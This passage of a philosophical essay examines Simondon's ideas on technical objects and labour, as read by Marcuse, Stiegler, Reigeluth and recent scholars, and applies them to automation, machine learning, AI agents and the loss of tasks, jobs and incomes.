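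In *One-Dimensional Man*, the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1964) borrowed more from Simondon and reached a gloomier conclusion. He quotes Simondon's remark that people had for centuries lent their bodies to technical organization as bearers of tools, which deformed them mentally and physically. Marcuse takes this to describe the exhausting manual labor that Marx knew. He says that mechanization has since reduced the physical effort but substituted mental strain, and that a machine operator's day now resembles a typist's or a bank teller's.

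Marcuse also quotes Simondon's view that a machine is open both to its own elements and to the ensemble around it. Simondon welcomed this openness, which gives a coordinator something to do. Marcuse thinks it deprives workers of their "professional autonomy". A trade confined workers, but it also let them stop production, and he believes they lose this power as machines merge into larger systems. Larger systems don't always take this power from every worker. A few signal operators can halt an entire railway because everything on it is connected, although most railway workers can't.

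Marcuse's most interesting case is the Caltex oil refinery at Ambès in France. According to a description he quotes, the workers' delegates went through the company's accounts as closely as conscientious shareholders, and the unions agreed to postpone wage claims when the firm needed to invest. In Simondon's terms, the delegates were starting to act as coordinators, since they understood the whole operation and wanted a say in it. Marcuse thinks the company was absorbing them. But they had gained some power along with a stake in the firm's success, since the managers grew uneasy when they began to dispute contracts and cost figures.

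Marcuse agrees with Simondon that people wrongly treat many questions about goals as ethical or religious when they are technical. For example, one could calculate the least labor that would meet everybody's vital needs. But Marcuse also warns against "technological fetishism". He says technology still depends on ends that come from outside it, and that the more it shapes production, the more it needs political direction. This partly fills the gap Simondon leaves about who appoints the coordinators. Calculating the least labor needed wouldn't settle who gets the free time, or who pays them for it.

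### Stiegler on lost knowledge and lost wages

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) put more weight on pay. His *Automatic Society, Volume 1* (2016; French edition 2015) starts from a forecast, published in the newspaper *Le Soir* in July 2014, that France, Belgium, the United Kingdom, Italy, Poland and the United States might lose between 43 and 50 percent of their jobs within ten to fifteen years. Stiegler (2018) later wrote that modern economies have stayed solvent by redistributing the gains from higher productivity, largely through wages. He warned that if algorithms take over the work, fewer people will earn wages, and fewer will be able to buy what the algorithms help to produce.

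Stiegler also worries about the loss of knowledge, which he calls proletarianization. He first used the term in 2001, drawing on Simondon's reading of Marx, according to *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*. A proletarian in this sense is a worker whose knowledge has passed into a machine, which becomes the technical individual while the worker serves it. Where Simondon would see a weaver at a power loom as relieved of a machine's job, Stiegler would see her as having lost her knowledge.

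Stiegler extends Simondon's account well beyond factories. He argues that workers lost their know-how in the nineteenth century, that people lost their knowledge of how to live in the twentieth, and that they are now losing theoretical knowledge as well. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he dates the latest stage from 1993, when the World Wide Web began to open digital networks to everyone, and calls the result "systemic stupidity". For example, a taxi driver who follows a phone's directions for ten years may never learn the city, while the company behind the app learns it from drivers' journeys.

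In *Technical Mentality*, Simondon hoped that post-industrial networks would reunite the inventor, the builder and the operator, whom industry had separated. His ideal product had a durable part that stayed with its user and standard parts that the user could keep replacing. Free software, which anyone may study, change and pass on, achieves some of this and is also Stiegler's model for the future of work. The two philosophers therefore agree on much of what good work looks like, but disagree about whether networks produce it by themselves.

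Stiegler's remedy for the displacement of workers by automation is to separate work from employment. He defines employment as a paid place in an automated system, and work as activity in which people develop and share knowledge. Automation would free time for work, and a "contributive income" would support people while they did it. Unlike Simondon's coordinator role, this would give displaced workers an income that doesn't depend on an employer needing them. But somebody would have to decide which knowledge was valuable enough to support, and would then have much of the power that an employer has now.

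*Proletarianisation isn't working*, a book review, considers whom automation harms most. One report estimated that jobs paying under £30,000 a year were nearly five times as likely to be automated as those paying over £100,000. Employers also use the threat of automation to hold down wages. When McDonald's workers campaigned for a minimum of $15 an hour, Ed Rensi, a former head of the company's American business, warned that the demand would only bring more automation. Stiegler's claim that proletarianization affects nearly everyone may be true of the loss of knowledge, but it obscures how unevenly the loss of income is distributed.

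One reply on Simondon's behalf is that Stiegler still treats technology as a means to human ends when he compares it to a drug that can poison or cure people depending on how they use it. Simondon wanted something larger, a "transindividual" relationship in which people communicate through what they invent (2017 translation, p. 252). This relationship would involve shared feeling as well as knowledge, and it would not depend on anyone's place in the division of labor. On this view, the end of tool-bearing is an opportunity, and Stiegler's reinvented work is one part of Simondon's project, though the project needs Stiegler's suspicion of commercial networks.

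The reply is fair to Simondon's ambitions and explains why he could regard the weaver's loss so calmly, but it is less useful to the weaver. Programmers who improve one another's code may well form the kind of relationship Simondon had in mind, but most can do so only because they have a salary or other support. Stiegler at least proposes a source for that money.

### The technician beside a learning machine

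Machine learning raises the possibility that learning itself might be automated, a problem that neither Simondon nor the readers of the 1960s had to face. Reigeluth introduces it through the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who predicted in 1964 that paid learning would become the main form of employment once machines did the rest. Reigeluth observes that McLuhan didn't consider this possibility.

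Reigeluth starts from Simondon's idea that a person's presence among machines continues the work of invention. A computer without a program has no purpose built into it, so a technician has to give it one, interpret the results and change the program when the results are wrong. A programmer at a weaving mill might once have written a rule that slows the looms by a tenth whenever breakages pass a certain number. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies records of past shifts and a measure of error. The program adjusts its settings until its predictions of breakages improve, and it may find a pattern nobody had thought of, such as a link with humidity.

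Reigeluth concludes that machine learning partly takes over the technician's presence without replacing it. In his view, a technical operation has no meaning apart from the activity it belongs to. In one of his examples, a program that advises on parole can estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, but people must still decide what counts as reoffending and how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. In the mill, somebody has to decide whether fewer breakages are worth making cloth more slowly.

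This goes further than Simondon, who denied in the supplementary note to his thesis that machines learn in the full sense. Reigeluth thinks a learning machine can take part in social activity, and that people can get to know one only by engaging with it, since nobody can fully analyze or predict its behavior. His argument about the role is persuasive, but "without replacing" means little to the people who held it. An employer who needs one technician instead of ten has replaced nine people, even though the role remains.

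### Readings from 2025 and 2026

Recent scholars disagree about how well Simondon's concepts fit computing. Alioui (2025), in *Le symbolisme technologique de Gilbert Simondon*, argues that Simondon took no specific interest in it. He overstates the point when he says that calculating machines are conspicuously absent from Simondon's writings, since one is the main example of an open machine in the 1958 Introduction. But he is right that Simondon has no theory of programming, which he attributes to the low rank Simondon gave signs. Simondon valued objects whose invention continues while people use them, but the signs in a calculation must be finished before anyone can use them, and a bit must not change while the computer is reading it.

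This matters for office work, which consists largely of handling signs. A call-center agent with a script has something in common with a tool-bearer, because the script does nothing useful until she carries it through a conversation with her own voice and attention. But she isn't shaping natural material, as a weaver shapes wool, so Simondon's definition of work covers her only if we stretch it. In a companion volume, *Penser le « numérique » avec Gilbert Simondon* (2025), Alioui applies Simondon's philosophy of culture to digital technology. He rejects the idea that a digital transition reaches culture from outside, and he sees an urgent need for political regulation.

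A panel in Milan in June 2025 featured eleven presentations on Simondon and AI. *AI after Simondon* (Iapaolo, Aires and Rella, 2026), a report on the panel, groups the discussion under four themes, none of which is employment. It also reports a caution from two speakers, Isabella Consolati and Freya Häberlein, that Simondon developed his ideas in response to particular machines and disputes of the mid-twentieth century.

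In an abstract that Iapaolo, Aires and Rella collected in *Simondon and AI*, Reigeluth argues that AI systems need energy, maintenance and many kinds of human labor to work. Simondon's technical culture rests on what an individual knows, but AI systems are too large for any individual to grasp, and engineers admit that they don't always understand what they have built. Reigeluth therefore wants a collective culture of maintenance and care in place of individual mastery. That would spread Simondon's coordinator role over many people and probably make it less grand, since maintenance can include a lot of repetitive checking.

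Matt Ratto and Sarah Gram suggest treating generative AI as an "open machine" in which people can intervene, rather than as a technical individual opposed to them. A language model is open in the sense that outside information alters what it does, so a user can ask the same model for a contract and then a recipe. But it may still be closed to repair, because a user who reaches it only through a company's website can't replace a faulty part.

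Ludovico Rella asks what changes when algorithms become agents that browse the internet or take control of a laptop. In Simondon's terms, an agent that opens a spreadsheet, fills it in, checks the totals and emails the result seems to be a technical individual, because it carries and directs tools through a whole operation. If so, office workers are now in the same position as the handloom weavers were, and Simondon would advise them to coordinate the agents.

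### Coordinating AI at work

Programming is a good test of that advice. A developer who once wrote each function line by line can now ask an agent to write it, and much of her remaining work is deciding what to ask for and reviewing the result.

At its best, reviewing code is close to what Simondon wanted. A reviewer who checks whether a new payment function will work with the existing accounts database is making two technical objects compatible, and she has to understand both. But if agents double the number of proposed changes and she has no extra time to review them, she may start approving them at a glance, which would make her an overseer in Simondon's sense. Her role depends on how much time her employer allows for each review, even though her job title stays the same.

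Simondon thought that invention would also remain a human task, but machine learning makes this view harder to maintain. Reigeluth observes that people value learning algorithms partly because they produce results nobody expected.

He also describes a technical object as the product of a long series of small inventions, some of them barely noticeable. If he is right, a machine can take over part of an inventor's role by contributing one of these small inventions, without inventing a whole loom. For example, a program might test thousands of shuttle shapes and find one that snags less yarn.

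Simondon could answer that people set the program's goal, but many human inventors also work on problems that others have given them. If finding the better shuttle doesn't count as invention for that reason, then much of what engineers do doesn't count either.

### Tasks, jobs and incomes

Perone, who reads Simondon as a guide to AI, says that losing jobs to technology transforms human activity without destroying human purpose. He advises people to redefine work so they can collaborate with machines, though he grants that retraining probably won't be enough. This is faithful to Simondon, but it doesn't distinguish between losing a task, a job and an income, which often happen separately. A developer who leaves the writing of code to an agent and reviews the results has lost a task but kept her job. Many handloom weavers kept their task and their trade for decades while their earnings collapsed.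 A threat like Rensi's can hold down a cook's wages before anyone installs a machine.

The forecast in *Le Soir* was about jobs, so it would not cover the developer or the cook. It would cover only part of what happens to a call-center agent whose employer replaces her with a chatbot. If she finds another customer service job at lower pay, she has lost a job and part of her income but still does similar tasks.

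Simondon's advice concerns the tasks a worker does. The former agent could learn how a chatbot works, where it fails and how to correct it, and she might find that more interesting than reading from a script. That knowledge would restore her old salary only if an employer needed it. Stiegler's contributive income would replace some of her lost pay either way.
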